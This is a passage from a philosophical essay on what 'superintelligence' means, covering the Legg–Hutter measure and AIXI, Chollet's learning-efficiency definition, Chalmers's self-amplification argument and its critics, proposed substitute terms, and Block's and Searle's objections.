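There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and the weights determine which abilities count. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects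 this appeal to Occam's razor.

A toy example with three environments and invented complexities shows how. A perfect record in each game scores a total of 1. One agent, Learner, begins the coin games by guessing one head and changes its guess if the results warrant it. The other agent is a chess machine that scores 0 at everything except chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess machine's expected reward |
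|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two double-headed coins | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two fair coins | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |

Learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/16 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.144. The chess machine scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so Learner's score is roughly 147 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

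### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, and initially treats simpler ones as more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It explores when doing so is likely to bring more reward later, and otherwise uses what it has learned.

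As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but no agent can beat its weighted average across environments. One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why even a perfect agent can fail. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

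Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score. Finding an environment's complexity means identifying the shortest program that describes it, but some shorter candidates may run for ever, and no general method can tell which ones will. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Researchers can estimate it by trying an agent in a sample of environments. The C-Test, an older, related test, uses a type of complexity that is computable because it accounts for running time. Its designers have tried its letter-sequence puzzles on people, with plausible results.

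Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't provide a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This defence is good but limited. If computability were the only difficulty, "far greater than human" could have a definite meaning even if it were hard to verify.

However, the score does not suit Chalmers's fixed multiple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others give none. A machine could therefore be 100 times as intelligent as the best human only if that human scored below 0.01. Leike and Hutter also call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. With those weights, no agent, including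 AIXI, could be twice as intelligent as one acting at random.

Subtraction works better. Chalmers's mouse comparison can be satisfied only if the best human is less than halfway from the mouse to AIXI, and nobody knows whether that is so. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

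We could also measure how far each agent falls short of the maximum. If the maximum were almost 1, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the score by only 10% but cut the shortfall by about 90%. This measure might better match what people mean by "far more intelligent", but it is another rescaling, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it.

### When the reference machine changes

Changing the reference machine alters an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose computer can imitate another using an interpreter program. That would matter little if we only wanted to measure complexity, but the Legg–Hutter weights depend exponentially on it. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

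Suppose we switch the toy example to a machine with the rules of chess built in. Chess now takes 1 bit to describe, the double-headed coins take 6 and the fair coins take 7. The chess machine's score rises to 0.5 and Learner's falls to about 0.07, so their ranking reverses even though neither plays any differently.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter later proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For example, an environment could give no reward forever if an agent's first action is the one a particular version of AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different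 action scores at least 0.999. A more elaborate construction gives almost the highest possible score to any computable agent we choose, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter accept that the reference machines in their constructions should count as unnatural, but no one had managed to say what makes a machine natural. One approach was to rank machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Another is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the machine from which to measure. Requiring a short interpreter also may not exclude bad machines. One of Leike and Hutter's needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine when its bias is set at the 0.001 level, although the interpreter in the other direction may be much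 longer.

Still, the proof shows only that some machines reverse a ranking, not that the machines a sensible person might pick would disagree about, say, a mouse and a mathematician. If estimates based on a dozen ordinary programming languages all put one system far ahead of another, that would be decent evidence of a real lead, even without a single correct scale to measure it on.

Genewein and colleagues instead use the score as a guide to what increasingly broad sets of tasks would measure, not as a literal test. They suggest that one could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest" or give those tasks more weight. Either change removes much of the arbitrariness, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Dennett's complaint would also apply again, because humans would be choosing what counts.

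Leike and Hutter prove that no machine can do at least as well as a person in every computable environment and better in some. If one could, we could call it superior without having to choose weights for the environments. But whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. For the same reason, no machine can outperform, in this sense, even an agent that repeats the same action forever. A definition that requires superiority in "all" domains therefore needs a restricted list of domains, and mathematics doesn't determine which ones to include.

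### Intelligence as efficient learning

The Legg–Hutter score measures performance across a vast range of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to new tasks. He regards skill as only the output of intelligence. A system with enough built-in knowledge or training can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have little or no ability to cope with new ones.

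*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the idea, H. Woodrow's description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses Chollet's version as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game in the same time, but one needs 20 practice hands and the other 20 million. The first has learned far more efficiently, but nobody could tell this by watching them play afterwards.

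On this view, even outstanding performance in every field wouldn't make a machine superintelligent. The 50,000 fast copies of Faculty, the imaginary company system, match the best specialists in almost every field, but we can't tell whether Faculty is superintelligent under Chollet's definition until we know how it learned. If each copy needed a thousand times as much material as a law student to master tax law, Faculty would be a poor learner despite its expertise.

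But this seems to leave out something we ordinarily count as intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that efficiency of learning is a rate, so a system that has stopped learning scores zero on it without having zero intelligence. A surgeon who could no longer form new memories, but could still diagnose and operate brilliantly, would not have become stupid. We could instead measure efficiency over a system's whole training, but then two systems with exactly the same abilities, including the same ability to learn from now on, might differ in intelligence only because of their pasts, which is hard to accept. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is more moderate: it doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence.

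Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the efficient use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Muehlhauser and Salamon divide success by the resources used, so they would have to call the rat more intelligent. The example is a good reason not to count brain size, but it doesn't refute Chollet, who counts how much experience a learner needs, because a rat that mastered chess after ten games would be more impressive than one that needed ten million.

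The Legg–Hutter score already rewards fast learning to some extent, since an agent that works out the rules early has longer to use them. But it doesn't adjust for built-in knowledge. A program whose designer told it to guess two heads would score perfectly with the double-headed coins, and Chollet would give it little or no credit for that.

An advantage of efficiency as a scale is that zero means learning nothing, so "a hundred times as efficient" makes sense. But anyone using it must still measure built-in knowledge and experience, and choose the tasks. Chollet's formal version relies on algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics behind Kolmogorov complexity, so it is likely to have similar problems with computation and choice of machine. On the choice of tasks, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks may measure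 aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

There is also a limit to how efficiently anything can learn from data. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, again with simpler ones counting for more. We don't know how far human learning falls short of that limit, so we don't know how much more intelligent than us a machine could be in Chollet's sense.

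### Whether "super" describes only the equipment

One could grant that a machine outperforms everyone and still credit its equipment rather than its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power, including taking in and processing information faster, keeping more in working memory, and running many exact copies that share what they learn. An accountant with a faster computer, a bigger archive and a hundred assistants gets more done, but nobody thinks she has become cleverer. Perhaps we should likewise describe the machine as an ordinary intelligence with vast resources.

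How good this argument is depends on the resource. Chalmers stipulates that speed is not part of intelligence, while Bostrom treats speed as one form of superintelligence. The Legg–Hutter score also excludes speed, because the agent and the environment take turns and the agent has no time limit. An agent that takes a century over each move scores as highly as one that makes the same moves instantly. Real tasks often have time limits. A chess player who needs a week to find the best move will lose on time, so speed is part of being good at chess as people play it.

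Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies of a model doesn't make the individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of copies might be much more intelligent collectively. So whether the copies matter depends on whether we are describing the model or the organisation.

Memory is the hardest of these to exclude from intelligence as mere equipment. The Stanford–Binet intelligence test treats working memory as one of its five main areas, so psychologists already count it towards a person's intelligence, and it would be odd not to count it towards a machine's.

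Legg and Hutter's simplest agents also show how more memory can bring a new ability. In one of their games, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. Their basic learning program doesn't consider its previous action, so however long it plays, it never learns to alternate and succeeds only by chance. A version that also considers its last two actions and their results can learn to alternate. In another game, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A program that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two learns to climb. Running the weaker programs faster would not help them find either strategy.

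A defender of the equipment argument could say that these are differences of amount, because the improved programs work in the same way and just consult a longer record or look further ahead. This sense of "kind" is too broad to be useful. A patient clerk with enough paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand, so no program would ever do anything different in kind from what the clerk can do. If the brain is computable, the clerk could also simulate Einstein's by hand, but we wouldn't conclude that Einstein was no more intelligent than the clerk and merely had better equipment.

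If "kind" means what a system can achieve with the time and memory it has, a difference in amount can produce a difference in kind, as in the two games. Either way, the distinction between amount and kind doesn't separate equipment from intelligence. Anyone who holds a strictly functional account also can't use it, because such an account ignores how a system gets its results.

The argument does hold against careless uses of the word. Faculty's lead over specialists comes entirely from speed and numbers, and people who hear it called superintelligent may expect ideas that no human could have. "A very large, very fast team of experts" would describe its abilities more accurately.

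### What the theory leaves open

A high formal score doesn't guarantee abilities that people care about. AIXI has guarantees, including a proof that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so, but these don't automatically extend to machines with nearly the same score. Leike and Hutter, who use a version of the measure that gives less weight to rewards in the distant future, show that an agent can come as close to AIXI's score as we like by copying AIXI's early moves from a huge table and then repeating one action forever. Nobody could compile such a table in practice, but the example shows that a high score alone doesn't rule out complete incompetence later on.

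The weights also limit what we can infer from a score about particular fields. Suppose the shortest program describing the practice of medicine is 10,000 bits long, which is probably a large underestimate. Medicine could then add at most 2^(−10,000) to any score, so a machine could be hopeless at it and lose practically nothing. A machine that learns well in general would probably learn medicine too, but that is a guess about how learning works, and we would need to test the machine to check it.

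We can measure how far ahead a machine is on a single task by how many experts it would take to match it, and how long they would need. This doesn't require a general scale of intelligence, and the threshold that Genewein and colleagues propose works roughly this way. Ratios have a plain meaning on this measure, since a task that takes 2,000 expert-years is twice as much work as one that takes 1,000. But the measure can't be used when no number of people could do the task, and it gives a separate figure for each task. If a machine could replace a thousand patent lawyers but not one good nurse, we would still have to decide how much law and nursing each count towards its intelligence.

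## Making the claim without the word "intelligence"

If nobody can say how much law and nursing each count towards intelligence, we could stop talking about intelligence and make separate claims about each. Chalmers does something like this in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 article. He wants a version of his argument that could persuade people who think there is no such thing as general intelligence, or that the idea doesn't apply to machines.

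### The argument in terms of abilities

Chalmers replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, specific abilities that we can compare between systems. The argument needs two of them. G is an ability that helps a system build other systems with even more of G, and H is an ability we care about. For example, H might be some form of reasoning, and G might be programming, since a good programmer may be able to write a program that programs even better.

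G(x) and H(x) are positive numbers that show how much of each ability a system x has. The other definitions are as follows:

- G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. If we score 100 for programming and could build a machine that scores 110, but no better, then G(us) = 100 and G′(us) = 110.
- G strictly tracks H if any system with more G than another has at least proportionately more H. In symbols, if G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G must have at least twice the H.
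- G loosely tracks H if enough G guarantees any level of H we choose. For every level y there is a level x, which some systems exceed, such that every system with G above x has H above y.
- G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever more capable systems that follows.
- G++ and H++ systems have levels of G and H far above any human's.

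The argument's premises are that some G is self-amplifying relative to us and that this G loosely tracks H in the systems that descend from us. Chalmers concludes that there will be G++ and H++ unless something stops these systems from using their abilities to create others. War, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue could stop them.

Suppose we score 100 on G and build AI₁, which scores 110. AI₁ has 10 per cent more G than we do, so by strict tracking it has at least 10 per cent more G′. Our G′ is at least 110, since we built AI₁, so AI₁'s G′ is at least 121, and it can build an AI₂ that scores 121. AI₂ can build an AI₃ that scores 133.1, and so on. If each generation multiplies G by δ, a hundredfold increase takes log_δ 100 generations. With δ = 1.1, that is ln 100 / ln 1.1, or about 48.3, which rounds up to 49 generations, the same as for intelligence.

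H may take longer than G to rise by the same factor. Chalmers gives the example of an H that rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold. If G grows by 10 per cent a generation, that takes 73 generations.

The result is very different if the gains halve each time. AI₁ still scores 110, but AI₂ is only 5 per cent better than AI₁, AI₃ is 2.5 per cent better than AI₂, and so on. The total gain is then

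1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

No generation will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than us. The first premise fails immediately, because AI₁ has 10 per cent more G than we do but only 5 per cent more G′ (115.5 against 110). Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious way self-amplification could fail, though he expects a 10 per cent gain in such abilities to make the next gain well over 10 per cent. He also points out that the amplification only has to last long enough to reach G++.

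Under loose tracking, H could stay flat, or even fall, for dozens of generations before it rises, but it can't have a ceiling. If H is the percentage of patients a system diagnoses correctly, no amount of programming ability can raise it above 100, so G can't loosely track it. We could instead count the number of patients per mistake, which can rise without limit. By that measure, a doctor who goes from one mistake in 10 patients to one in 1,000 has improved a hundredfold.

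So the choice of scale still matters, as it does for intelligence. If successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130 for programming, G isn't self-amplifying, but it is if we rescore the same machines as 100, 110, 121 and 133.1. Particular abilities have an advantage over intelligence here, because many have natural units, such as the time it takes to finish a job.

### What the restatement saves and what it gives up

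The restated claim is that machines will be far better than any person at particular things, such as programming and reasoning. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is a confused concept can still believe this, and can check it one ability at a time, without a general scale or a comparison with mice.

This version of the claim doesn't guarantee that abilities rise together. Chalmers lists some that people care about: doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these aren't self-amplifying. Being happier, for instance, doesn't obviously help anyone build a happier machine. The abilities that aren't self-amplifying will grow explosively only if they track another ability that is, and we need a separate reason to believe this of each one. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness.

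The original argument didn't guarantee this either. It was interesting only if abilities such as medical skill accompany whatever "intelligence" measures, and the restated argument makes that assumption an explicit premise.

Chalmers offers two ways to make the premise easier to satisfy. First, the link between G and H only has to hold within one type of system, perhaps those with a particular architecture. Second, G can track H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. If H is happiness, for example, a brilliant designer might be miserable and still know how to build happy systems, which could appear as offshoots of the main line of machines.

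This second relaxation makes it harder to keep the word "superintelligence". If G loosely tracks both science and diplomacy in the same type of system, any system of that type with enough G will be superb at both. But if G tracks only the ability to create scientists and diplomats, we might end up with a brilliant programmer that builds one machine for science and another for diplomacy. Machines would then far surpass us at everything on our list, but no single machine would be superintelligent under most published definitions. At best, the whole collection might qualify as Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence.

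Chalmers thinks it is an open question how many abilities will rise with G, but he suspects that enough will to make any explosion interesting.

### Replies and criticisms

In his reply to commentators, Chalmers makes a simpler substitution, of "understanding" for "intelligence". Three of the commentators had worried that AI would leave out something crucial to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen named embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn named culture. Chalmers answers that the argument still holds if we equate intelligence with understanding, since systems that understand more will be able to create systems that understand even more.

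That inference is hasty, because someone can understand music deeply without being able to build anything that understands music. Understanding might be self-amplifying, but we would need evidence of it.

Chalmers reports a parody that shows the problem. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. So if we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts this, partly because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and partly because of the limits of the brain. He says a defender of the original argument can claim that AI design is different. That may be right, but we then have to argue for self-amplification separately for each ability, because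 the form of the argument doesn't establish it.

Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may largely depend on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that greater intelligence brings a proportionately greater ability to design intelligent systems. He was therefore mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

The computer scientist Walsh (2016) did take it up in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He objects that the argument confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve one's ability to do it. For example, programs had recently become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't improved deep learning, the method behind them. Improvements to deep learning had come from people. In Chalmers's notation, Walsh's point is that one of G and G′ can rise without the other.

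The notation already separates the two, however, so the restated argument doesn't confuse them, but it does assume that they are linked. Similarly, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy's response to Walsh, points out that Chalmers says openly that his proof depends on the proportionality thesis. This clears Chalmers of the confusion but gives no reason to believe the thesis. Walsh's example is also less convincing for some abilities than for others. Nobody would expect a better speech recogniser to design better learning algorithms, but a better programmer might.

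In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion implausible. A later version calls them "undersupported". Thorstad grants that one may be able to restate the argument without general intelligence, but thinks doing so exposes a weakness in the evidence. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so the example isn't about intelligence. If the example is about design ability throughout, Thorstad says it "fails on both ends", because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything or that Turing was only slightly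 better at design than the average person.

He is right that the example can't support the first premise, which needs machines that are good designers. A success from early computing also can't show that returns will stay as high later. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that chipmakers maintained the pace of improvement only by using far more money and labour. Better designers might have offset some of that decline, so the estimate doesn't refute self-amplification, but it makes the assumption of 49 equal steps look less safe.

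In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a response to Bostrom's book, Benthall (2015) considers a specific ability, prediction, in place of intelligence. He asks how far a system could improve its predictions by modifying itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently improve the assumptions it holds before seeing any data, because it would have nothing to base the changes on. It would also have to get more data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that prediction is a poor candidate for explosive growth through self-modification alone.

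Chalmers's G covers more than self-modification, since a machine could also build a successor with faster hardware and better sensors. Benthall allows for these routes, but says their difficulty depends on the machine's surroundings. Even so, programming and prediction may well differ in whether they can explode, and we would miss that if we asked only about "intelligence".

### Substitute terms

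The G and H notation works well in an argument, but few people outside philosophy would understand a headline about "G++". Other writers have suggested terms that are easier to use.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. In his illustration, a superintelligence beats humans in 17 of 20 domains and a savant in two. He rejects "narrow superintelligence" as wordier and as a corruption of the established definition. "Savant" makes it clear that a system's lead is narrow, but not which domains it covers. It also leaves a gap, because a system that beats humans in ten of the 20 domains seems to be neither a savant nor a superintelligence.

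We can be more specific by naming a single superhuman ability. Benthall lists six "cognitive superpowers" from Bostrom's book: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A reader told that a system is superhuman at hacking knows what to worry about and has little reason to expect good medical advice from it. But "superhuman at hacking" doesn't specify how far the system surpasses humans. Some of the names are also nearly as broad as "intelligence". Superhuman economic productivity, for example, would require many different skills.

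"High-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, comes from surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do people's jobs. It ties the standard to work, which is easier to picture than intelligence in general, but it doesn't require machines to be far more capable than humans. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, proposes replacing "AGI" with "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that can join a team indefinitely and do a whole job from start to finish. Specifying the whole job is useful, because a system that does 99.9 per cent of a job may still need a person to do the rest. But a machine no cleverer than the workers it replaces could make them obsolete by being slightly cheaper.

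The term "transformative AI" describes effects instead of abilities, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, instead required it to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. That definition covers HLMI and superintelligence, and also narrow systems if their combined effect is large enough.

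The term therefore doesn't require any one machine to be good at everything, which is an advantage over "superintelligence". But it doesn't measure how capable a machine is. A superintelligence that its owners never connected to the outside world wouldn't be transformative, though a large collection of narrowly skilled machines might be. The effects are also hard to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it unclear which work counts as economically useful, and what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Readers don't necessarily understand the term any better, either. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, possibly because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

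Some writers on AI risk now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. They adopted the term because people had started calling systems superintelligent for being brilliant at some coding tasks, even if they were unreliable at much else. One argument for the longer name is that it is too clumsy to catch on casually, so it is more likely to keep its meaning. Its definition also specifies a comparison with all of humanity, which "superintelligence" alone leaves open.

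Critics of the new term reply that the standard definitions already exclude systems with only a few superhuman skills, so there is no need to give up the plain word. Others object to "overwhelming", because whether an AI overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. A machine that could take over a badly defended world might fail if the defences were better. If takeover is the worry, "takeover-capable AI" describes it more directly. It also covers a machine that takes over without being much cleverer than people, as human rulers have often dominated others without being far more intelligent.

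A further suggestion, "super-equipped intelligence", attributes a machine's lead to its speed, memory and number of copies.

The table applies each term to Faculty, the imaginary system whose 50,000 fast copies match specialists in almost every field but are only average at comforting people.

| Term | What it specifies | What it omits | Does Faculty qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savant system | A large lead in one or a few domains | Which domains | No, it is too broad |
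| A named ability, such as "superhuman hacker" | The domain | The size of the lead, and everything else the system can do | Only if speed counts |
| HLMI | Performance at human jobs | Any large lead | Probably |
| Obsoleting Machine | Whole jobs, done without human help | Any lead in quality | Only if it can also do physical work |
| Transformative AI | The size of the effect on society | Which abilities the system has | Only if people use it widely enough |
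| Overwhelming superintelligence | A lead over all of humanity | Which abilities produce the lead | Probably not, since the world has more than the five million specialists it could replace |
| Takeover-capable AI | The ability to seize control | How intelligent the system is | Unclear, since that also depends on our defences |
| Super-equipped intelligence | Where the lead comes from | What the system can do with it | Yes |

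"Superintelligence" means a single system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities, whatever effect it has on the world. None of these terms expresses all of that. "Overwhelming superintelligence" comes closest, but it keeps the disputed word and adds an ambiguity about our defences.

People often don't need a term as broad as "superintelligence". Someone worried about cyberattacks can talk about superhuman hacking, and an economist can talk about the share of jobs that machines could do. The word is hard to replace only when the breadth of AI's lead over humans matters. Even then we can say "far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task". That phrase is too long to repeat in every sentence, and we would still have to decide how to count tasks, but it doesn't suggest that one underlying quality explains AI's performance on all of them.

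## Whether performance is enough to call a system intelligent

Some philosophers would deny that a machine was intelligent even if it were far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task. If they are right, a machine could meet most published definitions of "superintelligence" and the word would still be wrong for it.

The case for using the word goes like this:

1. A system is intelligent to the extent that it can solve problems and achieve goals across a wide range of domains, whatever it is made of and however it does so.
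2. An AI could do this far better than any human.
3. So an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, and "superintelligence" would describe it correctly.

Premise 2 is a prediction about technology. The philosophical dispute is about premise 1, which is the functional account.

### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

Chalmers stipulates premise 1. For the purposes of his argument, he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where "behaviour" means only a system's physical outputs. Dispositions cover what a system would do as well as what it has done. For example, a coin that happened to predict ten football results correctly has no disposition to get the eleventh right.

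Defining intelligence by behaviour saves Chalmers a long argument. One of his routes to human-level AI is to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that such an emulation might have no mind and no intelligence. Under Chalmers's definition, an emulation that behaves as intelligently as a person is as intelligent as a person. Chalmers thinks the objections fail anyway, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this, because he is interested in the effects such systems would have. If a machine designed a cure for malaria, for example, patients would recover whether or not the machine had truly thought about the problem.

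A label can be true by definition and still mislead, as when a calculator is sold as a "superhuman mathematician". "Superintelligence" is a good word for these machines, and not just a permissible one, only if premise 1 is at least roughly true of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Block described a machine that converses sensibly but seems to have no intelligence. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It never works anything out. Block concluded that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

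The table would have to be enormous. Suppose the person can say any of 1,000 things at each turn. There are 1,000 possible conversations after one turn, a million after two, and 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, after 20. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even a chat of a few minutes would require about ten billion entries for every atom in the planet.

That doesn't answer Block, because he needed only a possible case. If intelligence is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, the table is intelligent, however absurd it would be to build. Chalmers's stipulation also implies this, at least for conversations that fit in the table. This doesn't hurt his argument, since a table of brilliant answers would be as useful as a brilliant thinker. But it is a good reason not to accept premise 1 as a strict definition of intelligence.

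The size of the table does matter if we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Suppose a real program takes up a trillion bytes and can handle any of those 10⁶⁰ conversations. That is 10⁴⁸ conversations for every byte of memory, so the program can't be looking them up one at a time. It must be exploiting what they have in common, perhaps using rules of grammar and facts about the world. This needn't be how people do it, and the program might rely on many shortcuts. But if a system with a realistic amount of memory performs excellently on problems that are new to it, that is strong evidence that it does something more like thinking than Block's machine does.

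A superintelligent table is also harder to imagine than a conversational one. For ordinary conversation, Block's programmers only have to write down what a sensible person might say, but they couldn't write down answers that no human could think of. They might find some by blind search, since a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but in most fields they would need an extremely lucky guess or help from something already superintelligent. The table would be like a book by a great physicist, which contains the results of intelligence but which nobody considers intelligent.

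We can therefore add to premise 1 that the system must produce its answers by a process that generalises, not merely retrieve them. This departs slightly from a purely functional account, because it restricts how the system works. The amended premise excludes Block's machine without requiring neurons or consciousness.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's 1980 objection applies to programs that do work out their answers. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

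Searle argues that programs manipulate symbols by their shape alone, and that this cannot produce the meaning that a mind's thoughts have. In Scientific American (1990), he wrote, "Just manipulating the symbols is not by itself enough to guarantee cognition". He also applied this argument to perception, understanding and thinking.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system, including the rule book and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

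Both sides rely on intuitions about a case that is very hard to picture. If the program needs a trillion arithmetic steps to produce each word, which is plausible for a very large language model, Searle would take more than 30,000 years per word at one step a second. A man with a booklet is the wrong picture of such a process, and it isn't obvious what we should conclude about something on that scale. This weakens Searle's argument, but it gives no positive reason to think that the room understands anything.

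Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down. This supports his argument only if intelligence is more like fire than arithmetic. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and a plan devised by a simulated strategist could win a real war. Solving problems therefore seems to be like arithmetic. Experience may be more like fire. Understanding is hard to classify because people use the word both for what someone can do with an idea and for what it is like to grasp it.

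Chalmers's more ambitious reply is that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person, and not just the same outputs, would share the important inner aspects of the person's mind. In his best-known argument for this, he imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support experience, then either her experience vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades gradually while she sincerely insists that colours are as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that her experience would probably survive. In his reply to his commentators, he grants that fading experience is strange but not logically impossible, so the argument supports his conclusion but doesn't prove it.

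The argument covers only systems organised like us. It gives some reason to think that an emulated brain would understand Chinese, but no reason to think that Block's table would, and little reason to think that an AI with a design very different from a brain's would. So Chalmers uses two standards, outputs for intelligence and internal structure for inner life, and a machine could easily meet one without meeting the other.

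### Searle's review of Bostrom

In his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, "What Your Computer Can't Know", Searle concluded that superintelligent computers were no danger to us by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He did not mean that they would perform badly. He accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, since nobody cares whether an autopilot is conscious. But if we fear that a machine will maliciously decide to destroy us, he said, the malice has to be real.

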